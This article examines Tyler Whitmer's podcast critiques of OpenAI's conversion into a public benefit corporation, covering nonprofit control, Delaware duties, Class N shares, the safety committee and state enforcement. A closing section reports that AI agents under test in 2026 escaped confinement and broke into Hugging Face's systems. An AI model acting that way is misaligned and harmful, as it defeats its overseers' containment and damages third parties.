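# Tyler Whitmer on the 80,000 Hours Podcast about OpenAI's Restructuring

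## The interviews and the structure OpenAI wanted to replace

In May 2025 the litigator Tyler Whitmer argued on the 80,000 Hours Podcast that OpenAI's newest promise, to keep its nonprofit in control, could turn out to mean very little. OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, began in 2015 as a charity, OpenAI, Inc. ("the nonprofit"). Its stated purpose ("the mission") is to ensure that artificial general intelligence (AGI) benefits all of humanity. OpenAI defines AGI as highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work. Since 2019 the nonprofit has had a business arm ("the company") that sells products and takes investors' money. On 5 May 2025 OpenAI announced that the company would become a public benefit corporation (PBC), a for-profit corporation whose directors must balance shareholders' financial interests with a stated public benefit. It added that the nonprofit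 would "retain control".

In the 80,000 Hours interview *Don't believe OpenAI's "nonprofit" spin (emergency pod with Tyler Whitmer)*, Whitmer argued that "control" covers very different powers. At the time, the nonprofit managed the company directly and could stop it from releasing a model that looked unsafe. A PBC has its own board of directors, and controlling a PBC might mean only electing that board. A nonprofit with no other power would have to hope that the directors it elected stopped the release.

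Whitmer's claim was about what would happen by default. He allowed that things might turn out well if OpenAI wrote stronger powers for the nonprofit into the PBC's founding documents, but he complained that it had not committed to doing so. 80,000 Hours went further in its introduction to the episode, calling the concession "in itself largely meaningless", but Whitmer's more conditional claim is the one worth testing.

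### Whitmer and the Not For Private Gain campaign

Whitmer is a litigator who was for many years a partner at the law firm Quinn Emanuel. In 2024 he founded Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology (LASST), a nonprofit that wants scientific and technological advances to benefit society without compromising on safety. When Rob Wiblin, the podcast's host, asked him in May how far a PBC's founding documents could favor the mission, he warned that he was "not a corporate lawyer" and not "the deal guy". The warning matters because much of the dispute depends on fine points of Delaware corporate law, but Michael Dorff, a UCLA law professor who has written a book on PBCs, signed the same letters as Whitmer.

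Wiblin largely shared Whitmer's view in both interviews, and in May he described OpenAI's original plan as "an enormous swindle of the public interest". Nobody from OpenAI took part, so the company's case has to come from its own announcements.

Whitmer came to the podcast as a coauthor of Not For Private Gain, a campaign that has published open letters and reports on the restructuring. The first letter, Not for Private Gain (2025), was sent on 17 April 2025 to Rob Bonta and Kathleen Jennings, the attorneys general of California and Delaware, whose offices supervise charities in their states. Its 37 signatories included ten former OpenAI employees, among them Page Hedley, Daniel Kokotajlo and the computer scientist Scott Aaronson. Three Nobel laureates signed it, the economists Oliver Hart and Joseph Stiglitz and the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton. Law professors such as Lawrence Lessig and Lucian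 Bebchuk also signed, as did the AI researcher Stuart Russell and several advocacy groups.

The signatories wanted the attorneys general to put thirteen sets of questions to OpenAI and to stop the restructuring in its planned form. One question was what had changed since 2023, when OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, praised the existing safeguards to Congress. The signatories also asked for a nonprofit board with the staff, budget and expertise to stand up to management. They argued that OpenAI had bound itself to a higher standard, had repeatedly benefited from doing so, and should not drop that standard under the pressure it was meant to resist. They did not claim that a commercial company could never build AGI responsibly.

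### A company under a charity

OpenAI's nonprofit is a charity, meaning a corporation without shareholders that must devote its property to a stated public purpose. Every Delaware corporation has a certificate of incorporation, a public founding document in which its founders can add to the default rules of corporate law but cannot contradict the statute. In the second interview, 80,000 Hours' *OpenAI: The nonprofit refuses to die*, Wiblin read out part of the 2020 version of the nonprofit's certificate. In it, OpenAI stated its mission, irrevocably dedicated its property to its charitable purposes, and declared that it was "not organized for the private gain of any person", which the campaign's name echoes.

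A fiduciary duty is a legal duty, enforceable in court, to act in someone else's interests. The nonprofit's directors owe this duty to the public, as the beneficiaries of the mission. In an ordinary company, as Whitmer described it in May, the duty means focusing on shareholder value.

Donations could not pay for what OpenAI wanted to build. OpenAI (2024) later said that it had received $137 million in cash donations and had estimated in 2019 that reaching AGI would cost around $10 billion. A charity has no shares to sell, so in 2019 OpenAI set up the company beneath the nonprofit. It began as a partnership, OpenAI LP, and later became a limited liability company (LLC). The owners of an LLC use a private contract, the operating agreement, to decide who manages the business and for what purpose, and the law gives them wide freedom over its terms.

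The nonprofit's power came from that contract, not from the size of its stake. It held only about 2 per cent of the equity, according to 2023 reporting cited in Not for Private Gain's *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (2025). But it wholly owned OpenAI GP LLC, the separate entity that managed the company. TechRepublic's *How OpenAI's Corporate Structure Works and Why Changing It Matters* describes a holding company further down the structure that pooled the interests of the nonprofit, employees and investors. The holding company owned most of the operating business, OpenAI Global, LLC, in which Microsoft had a minority economic interest. Investors' stakes gave them no right to run the business.

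OpenAI added further safeguards to this arrangement. Under the operating agreement, the company's duty to the mission and to OpenAI's published principles would "take precedence over any obligation to generate a profit", according to a passage that OpenAI published and that Whitmer and his coauthors quoted in their follow-up letter, Not for Private Gain (2025). Investors and employees signed paperwork that opened with a large purple box of warnings. As OpenAI (2019) explained, they had to agree in writing that those principles came first, even if this cost them some or all of their financial stake.

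The structure also capped investors' profits. The first investors could earn at most 100 times what they put in, and OpenAI expected to set lower multiples in later rounds. Everything above the cap belonged to the nonprofit. Only a minority of the nonprofit's directors could hold a financial stake in the company at any one time, and those who did could not vote on decisions where investors' interests and the mission might conflict.

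Altman testified to Congress in 2023 that OpenAI had "explicitly reserved" AGI technologies for the nonprofit to govern. The nonprofit's board would decide when the company had reached AGI, and Microsoft's rights to OpenAI's technology did not cover AGI.

Outsiders knew this structure mainly from OpenAI's own account. The operating agreement was private, and Whitmer and Wiblin both complained in May that the public could not compare the nonprofit's existing rights with whatever would replace them. Whitmer thought a PBC would be better in this respect, because anyone could read its certificate of incorporation. OpenAI wrote in 2019 that it might update the structure as the world changed, but that it would remain committed "legally and personally" to the mission. The 2025 dispute was about whether a new structure could keep that commitment.

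### The Charter and the promise to stop competing

The published principles that the operating agreement referred to are the OpenAI Charter, which is about one page long. Clark (2018), in written testimony for OpenAI to the US House of Representatives that April, described it as recently published. It has four headings: broadly distributed benefits, long-term safety, technical leadership and cooperative orientation. Under the first, OpenAI says that its "primary fiduciary duty is to humanity" and commits to minimising conflicts of interest among its employees and stakeholders. Under the third, it says it must work at the cutting edge of AI because policy and safety advocacy alone would not be enough. But the Charter also counts OpenAI's mission as fulfilled if its work helps others achieve safe and beneficial AGI.

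The Charter's best-known passage, which campaigners call the stop-and-assist commitment, follows from that last idea. OpenAI feared that the final stage of AGI development would become a race without time for safety precautions, so it promised that if a "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" came close to building AGI first, it would stop competing with that project and assist it. A typical trigger would be a better-than-even chance that the project would succeed within two years. OpenAI left the details to case-by-case agreements and did not specify who would judge whether a rival was value-aligned or how to estimate its chances. In 2019 it said that it was willing to merge with a value-aligned organisation even if investors received nothing.

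In the first release of the May interview, Wiblin mistakenly said that, as he understood it, the business had created the Charter and might easily change it. He later recorded a correction over the passage, saying that the nonprofit established the Charter in 2018, that the operating agreement bound the company to it, and that only the nonprofit could alter it. The dates support his correction, since the company did not exist until 2019.

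The correction matters because it means the company's managers could not drop the stop-and-assist commitment on their own, although the nonprofit's board still could. It does not affect Whitmer's related point, which he made to 80,000 Hours in May, that the Charter was only "a thing on OpenAI's website" unless a document with legal force incorporated it. The LLC's operating agreement did incorporate it, but that agreement would disappear when the LLC became a PBC. Whitmer wanted OpenAI to write the Charter into the PBC's certificate, where future investors could read it before they invested.

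That did not happen. The October 2025 settlement required the PBC to adopt the Charter as the principles by which it would pursue the mission, but OpenAI left the Charter out of the certificate. In *Our principles*, Altman (2026) then set out five principles for OpenAI's work without repeating the stop-and-assist commitment, an omission that Euronews (2026) reported. He came closest when he wrote that he expected periods in which OpenAI would need to collaborate with governments and "other AGI efforts" to solve serious safety problems before going further, which is much weaker than a promise to stop competing. In its September report, Not for Private Gain (2026) treated the Charter as still part of the settlement and asked OpenAI to confirm the commitment and describe how it would carry it out.

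### From the first plan to the second interview

OpenAI's case for replacing the old structure was mostly about money. In December 2024, it wrote that investors providing capital at the scale it now needed required "conventional equity and less structural bespokeness", and that the existing structure did not let its board directly consider the interests of those who would finance the mission. In an April 2025 court filing, it reported that recent investors had insisted on the right to escape some commitments, or to take their money back with interest, if OpenAI failed to simplify its capital structure. In May, Altman added that capped profits had made sense when one AGI project looked likely to dominate, but no longer did now that there were many.

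The April signatories answered that OpenAI had explained why investors disliked the profit caps but not why the nonprofit must lose control. OpenAI's second plan kept the move to ordinary shares and, at least in its wording, dropped the transfer of control.

The main events ran as follows:

- **27 December 2024.** OpenAI publishes its first plan. The company would become a PBC that would "run and control" OpenAI's operations, while the nonprofit would hold shares in it and pursue charitable work in areas such as health care, education and science.
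- **17 April 2025.** Not For Private Gain sends its first letter to the two attorneys general.
- **5 May 2025.** OpenAI (2025) announces the revised plan after discussions with civic leaders and both attorneys general's offices. The company would still become a PBC and the profit caps would still go, but the nonprofit would control the PBC and become a large shareholder in it.
- **13 May 2025.** Wiblin and Whitmer record their first interview, which 80,000 Hours publishes on 15 May together with news of the campaign's follow-up letter. In that letter Not for Private Gain calls the new plan a possible "step in the right direction", yet finds it "identical in most respects" to the old one.
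- **28 October 2025.** OpenAI completes the restructuring on terms that the attorneys general set out in two documents, a memorandum of understanding with California and a Statement of No Objection from Delaware. The nonprofit takes the name OpenAI Foundation and the company becomes OpenAI Group PBC, as OpenAI's *Our structure* records.
- **4 November 2025.** Whitmer returns to the podcast to assess those terms. 80,000 Hours publishes this second interview on 11 November.

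## Who controls the company, and whom its directors must serve

In May 2025, Whitmer objected to the word "control" and also argued that even directors chosen by the nonprofit would no longer have to put the mission first. These are separate arguments, because directors who owed their whole loyalty to the mission could still disagree with the nonprofit about a particular product, and a board that did whatever the nonprofit asked could still breach a duty to weigh profit.

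### Managing a company and electing its board

In Whitmer's example of an unsafe model, the nonprofit could stop the release without anyone else's agreement because it managed the LLC. A corporation's shareholders do not have that power. In their May letter for Not for Private Gain, Whitmer and his coauthors cited *Weinstein Enterprises v. Orloff*, a 2005 Delaware Supreme Court ruling. The court noted that shareholders can elect directors, sometimes remove them, and accept or reject fundamental transactions, but that holding a majority of the votes does not in itself give a shareholder active control.

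If the company were an ordinary PBC, the nonprofit could object to the unsafe model and threaten to replace the directors, but it could not cancel the release. Whitmer said the nonprofit had its "hand on the lever" and would now only decide whose hand was there. He thought having to act through the directors was especially dangerous for AI, because some of the harms a released model might cause are irreversible.

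A shareholder that can dismiss the whole board seldom has to, however, because the directors know about that power and would probably take its warning about a release very seriously. But in May it was unclear whether the nonprofit would have even that power, because Bloomberg had reported that OpenAI had not yet decided whether the nonprofit could fire the PBC's directors or executives. Whitmer told 80,000 Hours that he would be shocked if the nonprofit did not get at least the power to hire and fire directors. He also pointed out that the power to fire the chief executive, which the nonprofit then held, would pass to the PBC's board unless the founding documents set a different rule.

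### The duty to balance

Whitmer's argument about duty would apply even if the nonprofit picked every director. Under section 365 of Title 8 of the Delaware Code, the directors of a PBC must balance the shareholders' financial interests, the best interests of people materially affected by the company's conduct, and the public benefit named in the certificate. Under the same section, they owe no duty to a person merely because that person has an interest in the public benefit or is affected by the company's conduct. So even if a PBC had exactly the nonprofit's mission, its directors would not owe the public the duty that the nonprofit's directors do.

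Directors owe these duties no matter who appoints them. Wiblin said in the May interview that the nonprofit could fire directors who chase profit and appoint people who believe in its mission, but the new directors would also have to balance the mission against profit. Investors could sue them if they refused. The nonprofit could fire them too, but it would end up in the same position. Whitmer agreed that this was accurate for a PBC with an "off-the-rack" certificate.

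80,000 Hours overstates the point in its introduction when it says that directors by default "cannot legally prioritise public interest over profits". Section 365 sets no weights for the three interests, and its standard for directors is lenient. A balancing decision satisfies their duties to the company and its shareholders if they are informed and disinterested, unless no person of ordinary, sound judgment would approve of it. Directors would easily meet that standard if they held back a profitable model after alarming safety tests, and they might well meet it if they weighed the same results and released the model.

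The Not for Private Gain letter said more cautiously that replacement directors "might be required" to make the same choice as the people they replaced. The LLC's operating agreement imposed an obligation on the company, while the default rule leaves the choice to directors. This supports Whitmer's claim that the conversion would weaken the mission. It also means a nonprofit could achieve more by choosing the company's directors well than Wiblin's cycle of firings suggests.

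### What Whitmer asked for

To address this problem, the first request in Not for Private Gain's May letter was that the PBC's certificate state that its officers and directors owed their primary fiduciary duty to the mission and the Charter, and that all other interests, including those of shareholders, were subordinate. The wording was to be at least as detailed and as favorable to the mission as that of the operating agreement. The request relied on section 102(b)(1) of Delaware's corporate law, which lets a certificate define and limit the powers of directors.

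Whitmer was less sure in conversation. When Wiblin asked whether such a clause would end the balancing, he replied that "there would have to be some balancing", because the statute defines a PBC by it. He imagined a certificate that put "a really heavy thumb on the scale" for the mission. He did not know how strongly a certificate could favor the mission, since courts had decided few cases about PBC certificates, and he expected that shareholders could challenge whatever OpenAI wrote. At one point he described a much narrower aim than the letter's demand for a primary duty in everything. Under this version, the certificate would override the balancing "at least in critical situations", such as those involving the safety of a frontier model.

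### OpenAI's case for a PBC

OpenAI stressed in its announcement of 5 May that its mission would not change. Ten days later, its lawyers gave a fuller defence in a letter to Bonta, *Response to Petition for Attorney General Action* (2025). They were responding to a 9 April petition from a group of nonprofits, labor leaders and foundations. The petition was separate from the letters Whitmer had signed but covered many of the same issues.

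They argued mainly that the mission needed a company able to compete. They wrote that Elon Musk's xAI had raised more than $12 billion, that Meta planned to spend up to $65 billion that year, and that Google had committed $75 billion. Many potential investors in OpenAI's recent funding rounds had declined because of its structure. If OpenAI fell behind, AGI might end up with companies that had no charitable mission. On this view, somewhat weaker control over a leading developer protects the public better than full control over one that has fallen behind.

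In the November interview with 80,000 Hours, Whitmer replied that he had not seen OpenAI struggle to attract money or talent under the old structure, though he admitted he lacked the information to be certain. He also objected that the mission is to ensure that AGI is safe and benefits everyone, which does not require OpenAI to build it first.

OpenAI's lawyers wrote that the nonprofit would have the sole power to appoint the PBC's directors, the power to remove them "at any time, for any reason", and a right of consent over changes to the mission and any sale of the company. This settled the doubt about control that Bloomberg's reporting had raised. OpenAI also accepted Whitmer's premise about the directors' duties. Its lawyers wrote that Microsoft had invested under the old structure with "profit always subordinated to the social mission", but that the PBC's directors would have to balance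 three interests. They presented this as useful accountability to investors.

They also cited Mozilla, where a nonprofit foundation controls the corporation that makes the Firefox browser, as a precedent for pursuing a charitable mission through a business. The comparison does not help much with the duty problem, because the foundation owns all of the corporation, so the corporation's directors have no outside shareholders' interests to weigh against the mission.

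### The unsafe model under the October 2025 terms

The final terms were closer to the narrower aim Whitmer had described on the podcast than to the request in his letter. Under the California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025), the certificate must require the PBC's directors to consider only the mission on safety and security issues, and not shareholders' financial interests "or any other interest". According to Not for Private Gain, this rule is in Article III of the certificate, which also names the nonprofit's mission as the PBC's public benefit. In all other decisions, the directors must do the balancing that section 365 requires.

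The memorandum also preserved the Safety and Security Committee (SSC), a committee of the nonprofit's board. The SSC can require the company to reduce a risk and can halt a model's release, even where OpenAI's own risk thresholds would allow it. The nonprofit and the company must sign a contract that gives the SSC "an effective approval right" over the company's actions on safety and security.

The SSC can now order the company not to release the unsafe model in Whitmer's example. The PBC's directors are not allowed to consider whether the delay would cost investors money. If they defied the SSC, the nonprofit could enforce the contract or replace them. In this one case, the nonprofit has kept roughly the power it had over the LLC.

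Suppose instead that the company plans to lobby against a law that the nonprofit's board thinks humanity needs. The manager of the LLC could have forbidden it. Now the PBC's directors decide, and they may consider profit. The nonprofit's remedy is to replace them, as Whitmer had warned. Not for Private Gain named lobbying as a decision that the mission-only rule should have covered. The directors might also be free to weigh profit when deciding whether to keep the Charter's promise to stop competing with a safer rival, unless OpenAI treats that choice as a matter of safety.

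Much therefore depends on what counts as "safety and security". The California Attorney General's memorandum does not define the phrase, but it extends the mission-only rule to "all actions and decisions" that the SSC's members take in that role. Whitmer told 80,000 Hours in November that there was at least an argument that the SSC could set its own remit. Wiblin guessed that the SSC could probably also stop a dangerous model from being trained, although the memorandum mentions only halting releases.

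The SSC's other powers come from a resolution that the nonprofit's board passed on 15 September 2024 and has not published. In September 2026, Not for Private Gain reported that OpenAI had not explained how it interpreted "safety and security" or disclosed the contract that grants the SSC's approval right.

### Whether the mission-only rule fits the statute

Whitmer's doubt about what a certificate is allowed to do applies to this rule, because Section 365 requires directors to balance three interests, but the certificate bars them from considering two of those interests on safety issues.

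The California Attorney General's memorandum describes the rule as consistent with section 141(a) of Delaware's corporate law, under which the board manages a corporation unless the law or the certificate provides otherwise. A certificate can give the board's powers to other people, which is a good basis for letting a body outside the PBC's board decide on safety. Since 2024 Delaware has also allowed a corporation to promise a shareholder by contract not to take certain actions without someone's consent, which supports the SSC's approval right.

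Section 141(a) is a weaker basis for the rule that binds the PBC's own directors, because that rule leaves the decision with the directors and requires them to ignore the shareholders, rather than giving the decision to somebody else. A shareholder challenging the rule could also cite section 361, under which the special requirements for PBCs prevail wherever they differ from general corporate law.

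Defenders of the rule could answer that section 365 concerns how directors manage the company as a whole, so a certificate could settle one class of decisions in advance and leave directors to balance interests in all the others. Some expert opinion is consistent with this reading. Dorff, the PBC specialist among Whitmer's coauthors, joined in asking for an even broader priority for the mission by signing the Not for Private Gain letter. Jennings, Delaware's attorney general, made the primacy of the safety mission one of her aims in the negotiations, according to Delaware News (2025). Neither opinion binds a court, and the wording of section 365 leaves real room for a challenge.

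A successful challenge would do limited damage. The lenient test in section 365 would still protect directors who held back a dangerous model, and the SSC would still have its contract. But the public would lose the obligation that binds directors who would rather release the model.

### Class N shares and the removal of directors

The nonprofit's power over the board comes from a special class of shares, Class N, which gives it the sole right to appoint the PBC's directors and a non-exclusive right to remove them. In its letter of 15 May, OpenAI had likewise used the word "sole" only for appointments. Whitmer and his coauthors had also requested a power to dismiss executives, but the California Attorney General's memorandum lists no such power, so the nonprofit would have to work through the directors to replace the chief executive.

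According to Not for Private Gain, Article V of the certificate also lets shareholders remove a director by a two-thirds vote. Doing so over the nonprofit's opposition would probably be hard, because the nonprofit held 26% of the ordinary shares at the time of the restructuring. If each share carries one vote and removal needs two-thirds of all votes, the other shareholders hold 74% of the votes and would have to cast about 90% of them (66.7 ÷ 74) for removal.

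The barrier falls as the nonprofit's stake shrinks, whether it sells shares or the company issues new ones to others:

| Nonprofit's share of the votes | Share of the remaining votes needed to remove a director |
|---|---|
| 26% | 90% |
| 20% | 83% |
| 10% | 74% |
| 0% | 67% |

As a further safeguard, the certificate bars the other shareholders from removing more than a third of the directors in any twelve months. On a board of nine, they could remove three in the first year and would have to wait to remove a majority. Only the nonprofit can fill the empty seats, so investors can remove a director but cannot choose the replacement. The nonprofit can also remove directors by a simple vote of its own board. Whitmer told 80,000 Hours that the shareholders' power "shouldn't be a headline", which is reasonable given the numbers, as long as the nonprofit keeps a large stake.

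Under the memorandum, the nonprofit controls appointments for as long as it holds its Class N shares, regardless of that stake, and only its board can decide to give those shares up. In *We got California to intervene about OpenAI's corporate switch from nonprofit status*, an opinion article written with Orson Aguilar, Bracy (2026) explained what this means for future investors: the nonprofit could sell all its ordinary shares and still control the board. Bracy and Aguilar belong to EyesOnOpenAI, a coalition of more than 50 organizations that campaigned over the restructuring. If the nonprofit did sell all its ordinary shares, however, the bottom row of the table would apply, and two-thirds of the other shareholders could remove a director over its objection.

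The California Attorney General also secured protection against indirect ways of weakening Class N. The company needs the nonprofit's written approval to issue more Class N shares, to amend the certificate in ways that particularly harm the Class N holder, or to change the mission. It needs the same approval to sell material assets or to create other shares that can vote for directors, except for some Class B shares.

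Not for Private Gain reported that, as of September 2026, the company had not amended its certificate and the nonprofit still held its Class N shares. OpenAI was then preparing to sell shares to the public, and the campaign asked it to confirm that the Class N powers and the SSC's contractual rights would survive the sale.

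## What the attorneys general and shareholders can enforce

The mission-only rule and the Class N shares protect the public only if someone can enforce them. Under the old structure, the attorneys general of California and Delaware had that power. In May 2025, Whitmer warned on the 80,000 Hours Podcast that they might lose it when the company became a PBC.

### Why attorneys general supervise charities

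In an ordinary company, shareholders can sue directors who neglect their duties. A charity has no shareholders, and the people it serves are often too numerous or too loosely defined to defend their interests in court. States therefore give this job to their attorneys general. Delaware's attorney general represents the beneficiaries of the state's nonprofits, which for OpenAI means "all of humanity", according to the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025). California has a more detailed statute, the Supervision of Trustees and Fundraisers for Charitable Purposes Act, which extends to out-of-state charities that do business or hold assets in California. The California Attorney General (2025) relied on it in the memorandum of understanding, since OpenAI's nonprofit is a Delaware corporation headquartered in San Francisco.

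Delaware leaves it to a PBC's shareholders to enforce its public benefit. Whitmer said in May that the attorneys general would have no say over a PBC's conduct unless it did something illegal "that would implicate criminal law in some way". He was right that they do not supervise how a PBC pursues its mission, but his exception was too narrow, because attorneys general also bring civil cases under laws that apply to every business. Florida's attorney general, who had no part in the restructuring agreements, sued OpenAI in June 2026 over alleged deceptive practices, as Not for Private Gain noted in its September report. The court in such a case decides whether the company broke the law, not whether it served humanity.

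Under the LLC structure, the attorneys general could ask that second question about almost anything the company did. The nonprofit managed the business, so a bad business decision could also breach the nonprofit directors' duty. With a PBC between the nonprofit and the business, an attorney general can challenge only what the nonprofit does with the powers it has kept. In the earlier lobbying example, Jennings could once have argued that the nonprofit's directors breached their duty by allowing the campaign. Now she would have to argue that they breached it by leaving the company's directors in office, even though those directors were entitled to weigh profit.

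### Leverage without a power of approval

Whitmer did not think either attorney general had to approve the restructuring in advance. Their leverage came from being able to sue afterwards. Since OpenAI was already negotiating with both offices, he expected it would not go ahead with anything they opposed.

The October 2025 documents are consistent with this account. OpenAI notified California of the transaction on 10 and 13 October, about two weeks before completing it. In return for OpenAI's promises, Bonta agreed that he "shall not object", which is weaker than approval. That agreement was conditional on OpenAI having given him accurate information and omitted no material facts, and he reserved all his other rights. Delaware's document is also a statement that Jennings did not object, as its title indicates.

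Jennings had made the threat of a lawsuit credible well before then. She filed an amicus brief, a submission from a non-party, in the lawsuit that OpenAI co-founder Elon Musk had brought over the company's move away from its nonprofit origins. In it she disclosed that Delaware was investigating the transition, according to Mealey's *Delaware Attorney General Discloses Investigation Into OpenAI Organizational Move*. Whitmer summarised her message as "If this needs to be enjoined, we can enjoin it", meaning her office could ask a court to block the deal. Her review had begun on 9 October 2024, before OpenAI published its first plan, and she hired independent lawyers and the investment bank Moelis & Company to help.

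The threat seems to have worked. The Delaware Department of Justice says "engagement and prompting" by Jennings and Bonta led OpenAI to drop its first plan in May 2025. That is the attorneys general's own account, but OpenAI did change its plan after months of talks with them.

OpenAI also had leverage. In November, Whitmer told 80,000 Hours about press speculation that OpenAI's implied threat to leave California had influenced the state's officials. The memorandum makes this plausible. OpenAI's first promise in it is to keep its headquarters in California, and the introductory clauses mention thousands of jobs and more than $1 billion a year in economic benefits to the state. These have little to do with a charity's duty to humanity. An attorney general who can only sue must also consider the consequences of losing. Whitmer believed the two offices had settled for less than the mission required.

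Musk's challenge continued after the settlement. Whitmer, who called Musk "a terrible champion of the people these days", said in November that Musk's lawyer still meant to contest the deal. The case went to trial in 2026, with testimony under way in May. The lawsuit had not undone the restructuring by September.

Whitmer had also hoped that the trial would make the LLC's operating agreement public. He doubted that the attorneys general could force OpenAI to publish it, but he thought it would probably become evidence in Musk's case and therefore public, because it was not a trade secret. Not for Private Gain's September report draws on the trial transcript, in which two of the nonprofit's directors, Zico Kolter and Bret Taylor, testified under oath about what the nonprofit does and how the SSC has used its powers.

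### The second request and the terms of October 2025

The second request in Not for Private Gain's May letter was for a way to enforce the mission after the conversion. The letter gave OpenAI two options. It could give the nonprofit enough power over the PBC's board to make that board put the mission first, which would let the attorneys general police the company by policing the nonprofit, as they had before. Or it could write a new enforcement system into the PBC's certificate.

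Whitmer preferred to keep the attorneys general in charge. If OpenAI chose the alternative, he wanted an enforcer that had no financial or other ties to the company, was already responsible for protecting the public, and had enough money to take on one of the largest corporations in the world. Wiblin doubted that any private body could match a state, and Whitmer shared the concern. But he pointed out that attorneys general already rely on private enforcement in some areas, and he suggested that they could share the role with another body.

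OpenAI and the attorneys general settled on a partial version of the first option and created no independent enforcer. The attorneys general can act through the nonprofit where it has kept its powers, mainly over safety and the appointment of directors. They can also enforce the promises OpenAI made directly to them.

Some of those promises give the attorneys general regular information. Under the California memorandum, members of the nonprofit board's Mission & Strategy Committee must be available to meet Bonta's office twice a year, and senior people from the company every quarter, or more often if needed. OpenAI must help set the agenda and provide timely information about its operations and progress towards the mission. Whitmer regarded these meetings as a minimum, since OpenAI would find it hard to refuse a request for more.

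The company must also publish a report at least once a year showing its progress towards the mission. Whitmer noted that Delaware ordinarily requires a PBC to report only every other year, and only to its shareholders. Outsiders can check a public report and raise what they find with the attorneys general, which Whitmer promised LASST would do.

Other terms provide early warning of major changes. The nonprofit must give California at least 21 days' written notice before it consents to any of the following:

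- a change of control of the company
- a change to the company's mission
- an amendment that removes its sole right to appoint directors or materially reduces its other Class N rights
- a move of either headquarters out of California

An incomplete notice does not count as filed, so OpenAI cannot use up the 21 days while withholding important facts. Delaware has a similar notice requirement, without the condition about headquarters. Neither requirement gives the attorney general a veto. If Bonta disliked a proposed change, he would have three weeks to ask a court to intervene or to persuade the nonprofit to refuse its consent.

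The attorney general can hire outside experts to review these changes and charge the reasonable cost to the nonprofit. This partly provides the funded enforcement Whitmer wanted, but it does not cover experts for routine monitoring of the company's safety decisions. The money also comes from the charity that the attorney general is supposed to protect, not from the company.

If OpenAI breaks the promises in its memorandum with the California Attorney General, the state can sue in San Francisco Superior Court, whose jurisdiction both sides accepted. The memorandum includes no fines, so a judge would have to decide the remedy. OpenAI cannot end the agreement without the state's consent.

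The memorandum has two weaknesses that Whitmer did not discuss in November. First, its named parties are the attorney general and the nonprofit, although many of the promises concern what the company will do. If the company failed to publish its annual report, the state's clearest target would be the nonprofit, which would then have to press the company. Second, OpenAI promised California that the PBC's certificate would contain the mission-only rule. If the company's directors ignored the rule, OpenAI could argue that it had still kept its promise, because the rule was in the certificate.

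Charity law helps fill that gap. Not for Private Gain argued in November 2025 that the attorneys general could intervene if the nonprofit failed to remove company directors who undermined the mission, or if the SSC let a dangerous model through for commercial reasons. Whitmer likewise told 80,000 Hours that Jennings could sue the nonprofit's directors for breach of fiduciary duty if they neglected safety. Such a claim does not depend on the wording of the memorandum, but an attorney general would need evidence of what the directors knew and why they acted. Not for Private Gain therefore asked both offices to insist that the SSC record its reasons whenever it makes an important decision.

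### Suits by shareholders

Shareholders who think a PBC's directors have neglected its mission can sue them on the company's behalf, in what is called a derivative suit. In May, Whitmer expected little from such suits, because most shareholders with a stake large enough to sue would want the directors to care more about profit. Courts also defer to most board decisions under the business judgment rule. He said that no shareholder had won a reported case to enforce a PBC's mission since Delaware created the form more than a decade earlier, and he made much the same point in November.

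Few shareholders own enough of a company to bring such a suit, so the lack of successful ones is only limited evidence that they can't succeed. Still, anyone who sued OpenAI would have no winning case to follow.

By November Whitmer was somewhat more hopeful, because the certificate now contained the mission-only rule. Under the ordinary duty to balance, a shareholder has to show that directors weighed the interests unacceptably badly. Under the mission-only rule, it might be enough to show that they considered profit at all in a safety decision. That claim is simpler but could still be hard to prove, since directors are unlikely to write down that they released a risky model for the revenue. Wiblin wondered whether a judge could assess AI safety. Whitmer replied that courts regularly handle disputes over complicated technology and that Delaware's Court of Chancery is especially experienced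 in corporate governance.

Few shareholders could sue. Whitmer said Delaware requires those who do to hold, together, at least 2% of a private PBC's shares. That was $10 billion of stock at OpenAI's October 2025 valuation of $500 billion, and about $17 billion at its March 2026 valuation of $852 billion. Employees or small investors who cared about the mission would struggle to gather that much stock between them.

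The nonprofit could meet the threshold alone, and Wiblin suggested in May that it might sue as a shareholder. But it can already replace the company's directors without going to court, and nearly all its own directors also sit on the company's board, so they would be suing themselves.

If OpenAI sold shares to the public, the threshold would fall to 2% of the shares or $2 million worth, whichever is lower. At a $500 billion valuation, $2 million is one five-thousandth of the stake shareholders need now. Many institutions and some wealthy individuals could afford that, including investors who wanted to argue that directors had given too little weight to profit. The lenient standard in section 365 would protect directors against those investors too.

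The threshold also may not cover every suit over the mission. It appears in section 367 of Delaware's corporate law, which concerns suits to enforce the duty to balance. Shareholders could argue that the threshold does not apply to a claim under the mission-only rule, because that rule forbids balancing.

*42 States Subpoena OpenAI, Days After Its Trillion-Dollar IPO Filing* (Harvey, 2026) reports that OpenAI filed for an IPO a few days before 12 June 2026. In August, OpenAI's finance chief told employees that the company would be public in 2027 or sooner, according to reporting that Not for Private Gain cited. The 2% threshold remains until OpenAI lists.

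Even a successful suit might come too late, because cases can take years. Whitmer thought the power to sue after the fact "may be totally useless" once a dangerous model was in use. Courts can order a company to stop before it acts, but outside shareholders would seldom learn of a safety problem in time to request such an order. He therefore wanted "front-end filter control", which is mainly the SSC's job under the October terms.

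### The investigations and lawsuit of 2026

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing escaped their confinement and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The incident gave both attorneys general a reason to use their powers.

California opened an investigation in September. On 1 October Bonta announced that he had served OpenAI with an investigative subpoena seeking more details about the security of its models and the risks they posed, as Duball reported in *OpenAI faces California DOJ subpoena amid growing cybersecurity incident notices*. The subpoena was part of a broader inquiry into cybersecurity risks from OpenAI's models, according to Law360's *Calif. AG Latest To Subpoena OpenAI Over Hacking Risks*. California sued on 16 November, alleging that the attack was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards, according to the Los Angeles Times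 (2026) in *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public by building AI without safeguards*.

California could make that allegation against any AI developer whose systems had attacked another company, including an ordinary PBC with no history as a charity. The case therefore looks mainly like a use of the state's general powers, and it is poor evidence that the restructuring preserved the special oversight Whitmer wanted to save. The memorandum might have supported a related claim, because in it OpenAI promised to keep taking measures to reduce risks to "teens and others" from the development of AI.

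States also have powers that don't depend on the restructuring agreements. California's SB 53, which regulates large AI developers, allows civil penalties of up to $1 million per violation, including when a developer fails to follow its own published safety framework. The attorney general of New York, which is not a party to either agreement, issued the subpoena in Harvey's headline on behalf of 42 states a month before the Hugging Face attack.

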